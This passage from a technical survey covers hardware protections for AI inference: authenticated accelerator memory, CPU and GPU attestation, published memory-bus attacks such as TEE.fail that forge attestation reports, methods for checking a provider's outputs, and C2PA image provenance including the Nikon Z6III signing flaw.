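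TNPU keeps a table with a version number for each tile, a piece of a layer small enough to process at once. *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) places this table in the main processor's protected memory, which does have a tree. The tree is small because the table needs at most 8 kilobytes.

Seculator replaces the table with a formula. Suppose a layer updates three output tiles once for each of two input channels. The tiles' version numbers then follow the pattern 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, which the layer repeats for each part of the image. Shrivastava and Sarangi show that three numbers are enough to describe the patterns of many kinds of layer: how many times each version occurs in a row, the highest version and the number of repetitions. A tiny circuit generates the sequence from these numbers. Seculator's reported advantage over TNPU implies that it is still 5% to 10% slower than an unprotected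 chip.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. In Shrivastava and Sarangi's simulation, GuardNN is 44% slower than an unprotected chip, while GuardNN's own paper reports 5%. The simulation used 64-byte blocks and no cache for tags, so every access to data required a second access for its tag. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares designs more fairly by running several on the same simulated server chip with 16 gigabytes of protected memory. Its follow-up, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), reports the slowdowns again and adds the energy used for memory access.

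| Design on the simulated server chip | Slowdown | Extra energy for memory access |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, 64-byte blocks | 22.0% | 30.8% |
| Tree, 512-byte blocks | 8.5% | 21.9% |
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | 10.9% | 13.8% |
| MGX, 512-byte blocks | 4.3% | 8.9% |
| One tag per layer | Under 1% | Under 1.6% |

Enlarging the blocks increased speed more than removing the tree did. A tree with 512-byte blocks was faster than MGX with 64-byte blocks. MGX's 4.3% is more than the 1.6% that the size of the tags alone would suggest. Xuan and colleagues explain that large blocks often don't line up with the tiles a layer reads, so the chip has to fetch data it doesn't need.

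The simulated server chip reads 20 gigabytes per second from memory, whereas Nvidia's H100 GPU reads about 3,350. Based on the circuit figures in the 2026 paper, an H100 would need roughly 210 encryption engines running at 1 gigahertz to keep up with its memory. They would use about 35 watts, a noticeable but not prohibitive 5% of the GPU's maximum power. Checking tags would take additional power.

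The benchmarks cover image classifiers, speech recognition, recommendation and a few transformers, but not text generation with a KV cache. The cache should suit these designs because the model writes each entry once and then only reads it. However, serving software reuses the same memory for different conversations at times that can't be scheduled in advance, so the chip would need a counter for each region that the software can reassign. Dividing 20 gigabytes of cache into 2-megabyte regions would require 10,000 counters, or 80 kilobytes at 8 bytes each, which would fit on a large chip.

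### One tag for a whole layer

Seculator, SeDA and the 2026 design combine all of a layer's tags into one, so a model with 32 layers needs 32 tags instead of 250 million. The chip still computes a tag for every block it reads, but it combines the tags with XOR instead of storing them separately. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The order in which the tags are combined doesn't change the result, so different layers can read the same data in different orders.

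If a block's tag depends only on its contents, an attacker can rearrange the blocks within a layer without changing the combined tag. SeDA prevents this by including each block's address, version number, layer and position in its tag.

Repeated reads also complicate the check, because XORing a tag with itself gives zero, so a block that the chip reads twice disappears from the total. Seculator therefore keeps a separate total for the first time the chip reads each block and compares it with what the previous layer wrote. It also checks that the total of all reads is zero if the number of reads is even, or equal to the first-read total if it is odd.

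As published, this check can miss a change. Suppose the chip reads a block three times and a bit flips after the first read. The second and third reads produce the same wrong tag, and the two tags cancel. The total of all reads then equals the correct first-read total, so the check passes even though the chip has used damaged data twice. This can't happen if the chip reads each block only once, and checking each complete pass over the data separately would prevent it.

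Tiles often overlap, so the chip reads some blocks more often than others. The 2026 design chooses block sizes that fit the overlaps exactly. If one layer writes tiles 12 rows high, the next reads tiles 10 rows high, and the two overlap by 4 rows, the parts to cover are 8, 6 and 4 rows high. Their greatest common divisor is 2, so a block 2 rows high divides each part evenly.

Combined tags also delay the result of the check. With a tag for each block, the chip can reject a damaged weight before it reaches the multipliers, whereas with a tag for each layer, the chip has already used the weight by the time it finds the error. The 2026 paper also describes a single tag for all the weights in a model, which the chip can verify only after the inference has finished. The delay is acceptable if the chip withholds its output until the check is complete. For a language model, that means completing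 the check before releasing each token.

### Encryption without tags

Naskar's Tessera, the encryption-only design from the first section, shows why designers are tempted to leave out integrity checks. While the chip waits for a weight to arrive from memory, it can use the weight's address to calculate the stream of bits that will decrypt it. Naskar measured three processors and found that this calculation took 4 to 17 nanoseconds, while fetching data from DRAM took 39 to 72 nanoseconds. Decryption therefore adds almost no delay, and Naskar's model predicts 98.5% of the speed of unencrypted memory. An integrity check adds more delay because the chip has to fetch a tag as well as the data, and it can't check the tag until the data has arrived.

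The drawback is that an attacker can flip chosen bits of the weights undetected, as the first section explained. Naskar proposes a tag for each 64-byte block and an integrity tree with its root in a secure part of the chip. A mismatch would halt the transfer before the weights reached the accelerator. The tree is probably unnecessary, since Tessera protects only weights, and MGX shows that one version number on the chip is enough for those.

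AES-XTS, the encryption mode in most server processors, prevents such targeted changes but can make accidental damage worse. Flipping one encrypted bit scrambles a whole 16-byte unit, which holds eight FP16 weights. Most weights have magnitudes well below 1, but each scrambled weight has an even chance of having its top exponent bit set, which makes its magnitude at least 2. The chance that at least one of the eight is that large is 255 in 256. In unencrypted FP16 memory, a random flip hits a top exponent bit only one time in 16.

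### What commercial processors do

The first generation of Intel's SGX, which runs part of a program in a protected region called an enclave, had a complete integrity tree. According to Shrivastava and Sarangi, the overhead of the tree and its counters limited the protected region to 128 to 256 megabytes. The 16-gigabyte model is 125 times the lower limit. A program too large for the region had to keep moving data in and out, encrypting it each time. The GuardNN paper cites slowdowns of 5 to 20 times for neural networks that ran this way.

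Intel has since removed SGX from its newer desktop and laptop chips. The server version protects up to 512 gigabytes, but it uses only AES-XTS encryption, without the tree or the tags. Shrivastava and Sarangi call its guarantees far weaker. Intel gave up the ability to detect tampering and replay so that large programs could fit in protected memory.

Intel's TDX protects whole virtual machines and offers two memory integrity settings. The basic one marks each 64-byte block with a single bit that records whether it belongs to a protected machine. If the hypervisor tries to read or overwrite such a block, the processor detects the mismatch, but the bit can't reveal a change made directly in the memory chips. The stronger setting adds a 28-bit MAC, which the processor stores next to the memory's error-correcting bits to avoid a separate fetch. A changed block has a 1 in 268 million chance of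 passing the check. The MAC covers the address but no version number, so someone with access to the memory bus can still replay an old block with its old MAC.

AMD's SEV-SNP relies on access control. The processor keeps a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and blocks the hypervisor from writing to pages that belong to a customer. This stops the replays and swaps that earlier generations allowed, as long as the attacker's writes go through the processor. SEV-SNP doesn't tag the data, so only error correction detects a bit that changes inside a memory chip or on the wires.

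| Memory | Encrypted | MAC detects changed bits | Detects replay on the memory bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX | Yes | No | No |
| TDX, basic setting | Yes | No | No |
| TDX, stronger setting | Yes | Yes | No |
| SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia Hopper GPU memory | No | No | No |

When an Nvidia Hopper GPU such as the H100 runs in confidential mode, it encrypts and authenticates the data that travels between it and the main processor, and a hardware firewall blocks the rest of the machine from its memory. The weights are unencrypted in that memory. Only data in transit is encrypted, although Naskar lists memory encryption among the H100's features. Nvidia treats the memory as part of the trusted chip because the HBM is inside the same sealed package, which has no socket for an interposer.

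That reasoning covers attacks on the wires but not faults inside the memory. Hopper relies on error correction for those faults, and as described earlier, researchers have flipped bits in older HBM chips with laboratory equipment. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs. Published accounts differ on whether it also encrypts its HBM, but encryption alone would not detect a changed weight.

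Apple ships authenticated memory for a neural network, though on a small scale. The Secure Enclave, a separate processor in its phones that handles passcodes and face recognition, attaches a tag to each block of its memory and uses an integrity tree with its root on the chip. In recent models, this protection also covers the data that the Secure Enclave shares with the part of the neural accelerator that recognises faces. The tree adds little overhead because the protected region is small.

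### When a detected change stops the computation

A MAC shows that a block is wrong but not which bits changed, so the usual response is to stop. Seculator reboots the system. TDX shuts down the affected virtual machine, and Apple's Secure Enclave refuses further requests until the phone restarts. First-generation SGX locked the whole processor until someone rebooted it. *SGX-Bomb* (Jang et al., 2017) showed that an ordinary program could therefore freeze the machine by using Rowhammer to flip a bit in an enclave's memory.

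An attacker can therefore still block predictions, even though they can no longer corrupt them. Without error correction, blocking them would be easier than before, because a single flip anywhere in the model would be enough. Error correction repairs most flips before the MAC check runs. In the GPUThor tests on a protected A6000, 94 errors stopped the card and one passed silently. A MAC would have stopped the card on the silent error too, slightly reducing availability but closing the route to a full takeover.

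A chip could also try to repair a 64-byte block by flipping each of its 512 bits in turn and checking whether the tag then matches. If two bits are wrong, testing every pair takes about 131,000 attempts, which hardware could finish in around a millisecond at 10 nanoseconds each. The search soon becomes impractical beyond two flips, and each attempt adds a tiny chance that a wrong repair will pass.

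Damaged weights are simpler to repair because a clean copy usually exists on disk. The chip could reload only the damaged block and check it before continuing, instead of restarting the machine. If each replacement took a millisecond, even 1,000 flips an hour would add only a second of delay. Intermediate results have no spare copy, so the model would have to recalculate them from the last point that passed a check. For a damaged KV cache, that could mean processing the whole conversation again.

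These repairs help against another program on the same machine, but not against the machine's operator, who can withhold the clean copy or turn off the power.

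## Proving to a remote user which model is running on which hardware

The checks described so far take place inside a machine that a cloud customer never sees. The customer can't tell whether the machine has authenticated memory, whether the operator has switched that protection off, or whether the machine is running the model they are paying for. Attestation is meant to answer these questions. The hardware signs a statement of what it is and what it has loaded, and the customer checks that statement before sending anything private. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that vouches for its security.

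### From a fused secret to a released key

The details vary between manufacturers, but the sequence is much the same.

1. In the factory, the manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Software can't read the secret.
2. Each time the machine starts, it hashes every piece of software before running it, beginning with code that is permanently fixed in the chip. This is called measured boot, and the hashes are called measurements.
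3. The user sends a nonce, a random value used only once.
4. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it.
5. The user checks a chain of certificates that leads from the signing key to the manufacturer's root certificate, and checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of them.
6. The user compares the measurements with reference values for software they trust.
7. If everything matches, the user releases a secret to the machine, such as a private prompt or the key that decrypts a model's weights.

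In step 2, a chip can combine many measurements in a single register. Each time it loads a component, it calculates

new value = hash(old value, hash of the component).

Software can add to this register but can't reset it. If an altered operating system starts, its hash is in the register before it runs its first instruction. It can add more hashes afterwards, but it has no practical way to reach the value the genuine system would have produced.

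The nonce in step 3 prevents an operator from sending an old report, but the operator could still forward the nonce to a genuine machine elsewhere and return that machine's report. To prevent this, the protected program creates a new encryption key pair and includes a hash of the public key in the report. The user encrypts the prompt with that public key, so only the program that produced the report can read it. Intel's and AMD's reports each have a 64-byte field for such data.

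### What Nvidia's report contains

Nvidia has released only part of the code behind its scheme. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out the rest from patents, open-source drivers and the messages between the driver and an H100 GPU.

Each H100 has a secret, the Device Identity Key, fused into the chip. When the GPU starts, its permanent code loads the first piece of replaceable firmware, and the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on it. The GPU then combines the Device Identity Key with measurements of the firmware to derive the Attestation Key, which signs the reports. Different firmware should therefore produce a different signing key.

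The chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies the two for its own keys, and the driver supplies the other three, including Nvidia's root certificate. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the checking program replaces the driver's root with its own copy of Nvidia's. The program also queries an Nvidia server to check whether any certificate has been revoked.

The report has room for 64 measurements and a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The measurements are hashes of firmware and configuration settings. The checking program downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements. A single mismatch makes the check fail. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. Nvidia's tools also let the user supply a nonce.

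None of these measurements is a hash of the model, so a GPU can produce the same measurements whether it is running the published Llama weights, a tampered copy of them or a weather forecast.

### Why the CPU needs its own report

The GPU depends on a driver that runs on the main processor. At startup, the two agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it to protect the data and commands that pass between them. If the driver runs in an ordinary virtual machine, the operator can read these keys from memory and use them to read or alter the traffic. The GPU would still pass attestation because nothing is wrong with it.

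The driver must therefore run in a confidential virtual machine, protected by Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, found that most designs for protected GPUs depend on a protected CPU in this way. The user checks the CPU's report, which covers the virtual machine's software, and that software checks the GPU. The user can trust the GPU check only if the CPU report is genuine.

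Gu and colleagues also tested how well an H100 keeps the host machine out. They read all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers that the host can address. About 330,000 (7.94%) returned a value other than zero or an error code in normal mode, compared with only 1,042 in confidential mode. Nvidia doesn't document what most of these 1,042 do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is dangerous.

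Gu and colleagues found a weakness in the channel that carries the driver's management commands. The commands are encrypted, but the pointers that track the queue aren't. They warn that a hostile host could change these pointers to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. They reported the problem to Nvidia and recommend encrypting the pointers. The paper doesn't show anyone changing a model's weights this way.

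### Connecting the weights to the report

The first step is to establish which weights are genuine. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Anyone with the model can then detect changed, missing or added files. Publishers can sign with their own key or use Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log.

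The signature doesn't show which version is current, and it is of little use to a cloud customer who doesn't have the files. The customer needs evidence that the machine checked its weights against the signed manifest. There are two main ways to provide that evidence.

One way is to put the expected hash in the virtual machine's measured configuration. Tinfoil, a company that sells private access to open models, does this. It packages a model as a read-only disk image and builds a tree of hashes over it with the Linux feature dm-verity. The measured configuration contains the root of the tree, so substituting another model changes the CPU's report. Linux checks each block of the image as it reads it, which prevents the operator from passing the check with one file and then swapping in another. With 4-kilobyte blocks and 32-byte hashes, the tree for a 16-gigabyte model is about 126 megabytes,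 or 0.8% of the model's size.

The other way is to hash the weights while loading them and add the result to the report. This suits a service that changes models often, because the operator doesn't need a new configuration for each one. The program has to copy the weights into protected memory before hashing them, because the operator could replace a file on an ordinary disk between the check and the load.

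*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that runs a safety benchmark on a Llama 3.1 model inside a trusted execution environment and produces a signed statement linking the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the test questions. This could help when a model is secret, because the public can't judge the model from its hash alone. An auditor could test the model once, and users could then check that the service is still running a model with the same hash.

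Owners of secret models also use attestation to protect their weights. The owner uploads the model encrypted and keeps the key on a separate server, which releases it only to a machine whose attestation report passes every check. This assures the owner that the weights go only to approved software, but the user still can't be sure that the software uses them, because a program could request the key and then load different weights. To rule this out, the user has to know what the measured program does, which usually requires its source code and a way to build an identical copy.

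Whichever method the service uses, the hash describes the weights as they were when the machine loaded them. If a bit flips in the GPU's memory an hour later, the next report will contain the same hash.

### What protection costs in 2026

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how confidential computing affects performance on a server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor. They ran each test with and without protection on the same machine. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field.

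| Model | Workload | GPUs | Tokens per second lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 2,048-token replies | 4 | about 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2,048-token replies | 8 | about 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 256-token replies | 8 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | ten prompt and reply lengths | 1 | 1.2% (median), 6.5% (worst) |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 16 to 64 requests at once | 1 | 34–39% |

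The GPU calculates as fast as before, but communicating with it takes longer. Submitting work to the GPU takes 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without, because the commands pass through an encrypted channel. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 submissions to generate one token for every user in the batch. This added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and cut output by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by grouping the commands into a single submission.

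The loss for Qwen3-8B has a different cause. Standard serving software copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one. With protection on, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. The modified software moves the copying to a separate thread.

Asad and Grunseid say this change reduces the loss on "the same single-GPU workload" from 35–39% to under 1%, but their tables compare two different models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B. The larger model takes longer over each token, so a fixed delay would slow it by a smaller percentage even without the change. Better evidence comes from a separate test, in which the change reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection.

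Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds a delay that software can't remove. Most of the delay occurs while the model reads the prompt, so it slows short replies proportionally more. Training involves more of this traffic. On eight GPUs, training a 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers, although the paper's summary gives only a range of 10–13%.

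*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 4–8% for the older H100. These figures are all for a model already in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without. At those speeds, loading a 16-gigabyte model takes 4.6 seconds instead of 0.3. Another of their tests reached about 10 gigabytes per second with protection, so the delay depends on the setup.

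Slow loading hurts services that keep switching models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) switched one H100 among three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, so turning protection on reduced it by 31–41%. Half the requests finished within 40 seconds with protection, compared with 70% without it.

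Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation itself takes. It happens once per connection or start-up rather than once per token, so it should add little overhead to a long-running service.

### How TEE.fail produced false reports

All seven steps depend on the signing keys staying secret. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that used interposers on the memory bus to break the protection of server processors. A group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, then extended it to newer memory in TEE.fail. A separate team developed Battering RAM.

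| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | Redirects accesses to memory | Reads only | Reads only |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Technologies affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

TEE.fail matters most for AI services because it affects TDX and SEV-SNP, the technologies that Nvidia's scheme relies on. Chuang and colleagues used it to extract a key that certifies the other attestation keys on an Intel machine, even though the machine had every security update and Intel's system rated it as fully trusted. With the stolen key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, even one with no protection running. One forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still received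 Intel's highest rating, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual.

A dishonest provider with such a key could forge a report that contains the hash of a published model and then serve an altered one. It could also send a forged report to a model owner's key server and receive the decryption key for the weights. In both cases, the forged report would pass every check, even if the user or the key server carried out the checks correctly.

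Chuang and colleagues also got past Nvidia's attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own machine. Only the CPU's report could show whether the GPU was in that machine, and they could forge it. They then ran a language model interface and a programming tool without any protection while both passed Nvidia's checks.

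On AMD's newest processors, the researchers extracted a signing key from a program running in a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the signals on the wires. The attack exposes a customer's secret, which is serious, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports.

Estimates of how long TEE.fail takes range from three minutes, in the account that Schneier quotes, to about 15, from the Ritual developer. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a dishonest operator already has. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. That is limited reassurance, because a passive interposer leaves no changes in memory for an investigator to find.

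### The weakness the attacks share

Server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces identical encrypted data. Someone monitoring the memory bus can't read the value directly, but can see that it has repeated. If there are only a few possible values, these repetitions can reveal which one the processor is using. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered secret keys by observing memory traffic while the processor used them to sign.

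Battering RAM instead exploits the same encryption's lack of replay protection, described earlier. Intel says the stronger TDX memory setting, which adds a MAC to each block, gives additional protection against Battering RAM. A MAC doesn't protect against TEE.fail, because its interposer doesn't change any data.

Including a version number in the encryption as well as in the MAC would address both problems, because the same value would produce different ciphertext each time the processor wrote it. First-generation SGX worked this way, but Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change the encryption in existing server processors.

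Other remedies offer only partial protection. According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap researchers suggested adding more randomness to the data in each encrypted block, encrypting the signature inside the report and running the memory at higher speeds. A month later, TEE.fail succeeded against DDR5, which is faster than DDR4, so higher speeds alone don't seem to be enough.

### Who can accept that physical attacks are out of scope

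Intel and AMD don't regard these attacks as defects in their products. Intel says its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with physical access to the wires, and it didn't list the SGX attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fixes, for the same reason.

A company that rents servers from a large cloud provider can reasonably accept this. Its main concerns may be remote intruders, other customers and individual administrators, none of whom can usually attach equipment to a server. The provider's guards and access controls protect against physical tampering. The Ritual developer points out that installing an interposer in the provider's data center would involve several people and leave witnesses.

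The position is much less acceptable if the user wants to check the very person who has physical access. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with their own server if it passes attestation, so the operator could carry out the attack at home. A regulator who wants proof of which model a company runs in its own data centre has the same problem. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, also mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to the hardware.

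A user who trusts a particular data centre still has to know that the machine is there, which a standard TDX report doesn't show. Google publishes the firmware for its TDX virtual machines, but anyone can run that firmware on their own server and get a report that looks the same. When the forum post appeared, Google didn't sign statements linking particular processors to its data centres, although work on this was reportedly under way.

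Microsoft's cloud does provide such a signature, but the TDX measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software beneath the customer's system, while Microsoft's own signed records cover the customer's software. Amazon's Nitro system is simpler, with one signed document that can be verified against Amazon's root certificate. Nitro doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's processors do, and the user has to trust Amazon for everything.

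Intel has designed a standard statement called a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs the identity number of each processor it controls. If the owner resets a processor's identity after a suspected theft of its keys, the old statements no longer apply. Intel hadn't released the tools for this when the post appeared. Some blockchain projects already restrict access to machines in known locations or keep lists of approved processors. These measures make stolen keys less useful, but the user has to trust the operator's word about who can touch the hardware.

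### Attacks that only need software

A report can also mislead when some of the software that affects a machine isn't measured. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest's operating system runs with access to all of its memory. *BadAML* (2025) showed that a malicious host could use these programs to take control of a protected virtual machine. The Ritual developer says that another company reproduced the attack on an AMD server and that Google's service didn't provide signed reference values for the tables. If a system doesn't measure the tables, its report looks the same with or without the malicious code. Measuring them and checking them against known values would fix this without new hardware.

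Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe TDXRay, a software attack that recovers users' prompts from Intel's protected virtual machines. Before a language model processes a prompt, the main processor converts each piece of text into a token by looking it up in a table. The memory that the lookup accesses depends on the text. The host can't read that memory, but it can detect which parts the program uses because it shares the processor's caches with the virtual machine.

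The leak happens before the prompt reaches the GPU, so protecting the GPU does not prevent it. The researchers confirmed the leak on three recent generations of Intel server processors. They also wrote a version of the lookup that accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the text is, and report that the extra time is acceptable.

TDXRay reveals prompts but doesn't forge reports or change predictions. A leak can still lead to forgery, as in TEE.fail, which used a leaked secret to forge reports. Intel doesn't claim that TDX prevents physical attacks or leaks through shared caches.

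### Checking the answers instead of the machine

A user who doesn't trust the hardware can check the provider's results. If the weights are public, the simplest way is to run some of the same prompts on a trusted copy. The two outputs may differ slightly even if the provider is honest, because GPUs can add numbers in different orders and round the results differently. Comparing exact hashes of the model's internal values would therefore cause false alarms.

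TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues at Prime Intellect presented in 2025, allows for these differences. For every 32 tokens, the provider records a compressed fingerprint of the largest values in the model's last layer. The checker runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and tests whether the same positions have nearly the same values. Checking is much faster than generating the reply because the model can process all the tokens at once.

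Each fingerprint is 258 bytes, so a 1,000-token reply needs about 8 kilobytes. Storing the full values for just 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B would take 262 kilobytes. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms. Those changes affect most of the calculation, so the tests provide little evidence that the method would detect a single flipped bit. A backdoor would be especially hard to detect, because the fingerprints of ordinary replies would look normal.

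A provider could also cheat by writing the reply with a small model and then running the text through the promised model to create valid fingerprints. Checking which tokens the provider chose makes this harder. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues have the provider and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines how a model picks among likely tokens. An honest provider should then choose almost exactly the tokens that the checker expects. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original, and the provider only has to send the reply.

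The checker doesn't need to test every reply. If it tests a random share p, and the provider cheats on n replies that a test would expose, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Testing 1% of replies gives a 95% chance of catching a provider who cheats 300 times, but only a 1% chance of catching one who changes a single important answer. The provider also must not know which replies the checker will test until after sending them.

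Another option is to send the same prompt to several independent operators and compare the answers, with some allowance for rounding. One honest operator is then enough to reveal that something is wrong. The Ritual developer notes that this weakens privacy, because every extra operator could leak the prompt.

Unlike these methods, zero-knowledge proofs don't require anyone to have a trusted copy of the model. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash and prevents the provider from changing them later. With each answer, it sends a proof that the answer came from those weights and the user's input. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the provider's hardware. A flipped weight would also make the proof fail, because the weights would no longer match the commitment.

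Producing a proof takes a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took up to 15 minutes on a GPU to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took a few seconds to check. The same GPU can run an ordinary pass over about 2,000 tokens in a fraction of a second, so proving the pass took thousands of times as long as running it. Proofs are more practical for smaller models. *zkGPT* (2025) reports proofs for GPT-2, which has about a hundredth as many parameters, in under 25 seconds.

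Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it, is sometimes proposed for the same purpose. Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times that of ordinary calculation. It would keep the prompt private even on an untrusted machine, but it wouldn't show that the provider had used the right weights.

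## Proving where an input came from

Attestation gives a user evidence about the weights but not about the input. Nobody can publish the hash of a photograph before it is taken, so evidence about an image has to come from the camera, at or soon after capture.

### From light to accelerator

When light hits an image sensor, each pixel collects an electric charge, which the sensor turns into a number. The rest of the path to the accelerator, described in the first section, may also include saving the picture as a file and editing it. A device can attach a signature or a MAC at several points on this path, but each one reveals only changes made after it was attached.

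| Where | What the signature or MAC covers | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| In the sensor | Raw pixel values | A staged scene, or interference with the charges |
| On the wires from the sensor | Each frame in transit | Faults or tampering inside the sensor |
| In the camera's processor | The finished picture | False pixels fed in earlier, or altered camera software |
| In the file, after editing | The edited picture and its stated history | False statements by the editing program |
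| On the link into the protected computation | The data sent to the model | Any change before sending |

### What a C2PA signature covers

Canon, Google, Nikon and Sony use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Under the C2PA specification, *Content Credentials*, the camera adds a signed record called a manifest to the image file in four steps.

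1. It hashes the file, leaving out the stretch that will hold the manifest, because a file can't contain its own hash.
2. It writes a set of assertions, which are statements such as that hash, the camera model and the capture time.
3. It lists the hashes of the assertions in a short document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key.

If someone changes a pixel, the file no longer matches its recorded hash. If they also update the hash, they change an assertion, so the claim has to change too, which invalidates the signature.

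The key belongs to the camera or editing program. An authority on the C2PA Trust List issues its certificate only if the product has passed a security evaluation. The certificate also includes an assurance level. Google says its Pixel 10 camera app has reached Level 2, the highest that C2PA currently defines, with the help of a separate security chip.

Cropping a photo produces a new file that the camera's signature doesn't match. The editing program therefore adds a second manifest, which contains a new hash, a description of the edits and a reference to the original as an "ingredient". The program signs this manifest with its own key. C2PA recommends signing only at significant moments, such as exporting a finished picture, because it takes work and may require online services.

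A verifier starts with the newest manifest.

1. It checks the signature and the signer's certificate.
2. It checks the timestamp, to find out whether the certificate was valid when the program signed.
3. It checks whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.
4. It compares the assertions with the hashes in the claim.
5. It checks the manifests of the ingredients in the same way.
6. It hashes the file and compares the result with the recorded hash.

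Editing leaves a gap in this chain. The edited file normally keeps the original's manifest but not its pixels, so the verifier can confirm that a camera signed some picture but can't compare that picture with the edited one. If a compromised program falsely records that it only cropped the photo, the verifier can't detect the lie. Apple (2026) makes this objection to C2PA-based systems.

Another problem with the part of the file that the hash leaves out is that a verifier can't detect changes there. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points this out and argues that the protection should extend to all of the file's metadata.

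Authentic images can also fail a signature check. Recompressing an image invalidates the hash even if the picture looks identical, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains, and social media sites often strip the manifest. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of forgery on the open web, but the owner of a closed system, such as a factory camera connected to a defect detector, can reject every unsigned image.

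### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Just over a week later, owners learned that the camera would sign pictures it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes the flaw, which photographer Adam Horshack found.

The problem was in the multiple-exposure mode, which can blend a new photo with an earlier one from the memory card. The camera accepted earlier photos from other cameras, even cameras that didn't sign their pictures. Horshack blended an unsigned photo of the words "Hacked by Horshack!" with a completely black exposure, so the result looked like the unsigned photo. The camera signed the result, and an online verification tool accepted it. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

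The camera had produced that exact file and nobody had changed it since, so the signature was valid. But it was misleading, because people take a camera's signature to mean that its sensor recorded the scene, and this sensor had recorded only darkness.

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. It later told users in an email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, that the certificates it had issued "will be invalidated". The credentials on genuine photos became invalid along with those on the fakes.

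Revoking the certificates worked only if verification tools checked for revocation. Many did not by default and continued to accept Horshack's images, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The images failed verification when he turned the check on. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing images until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. The signing service was still disabled almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

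### Signing inside the sensor

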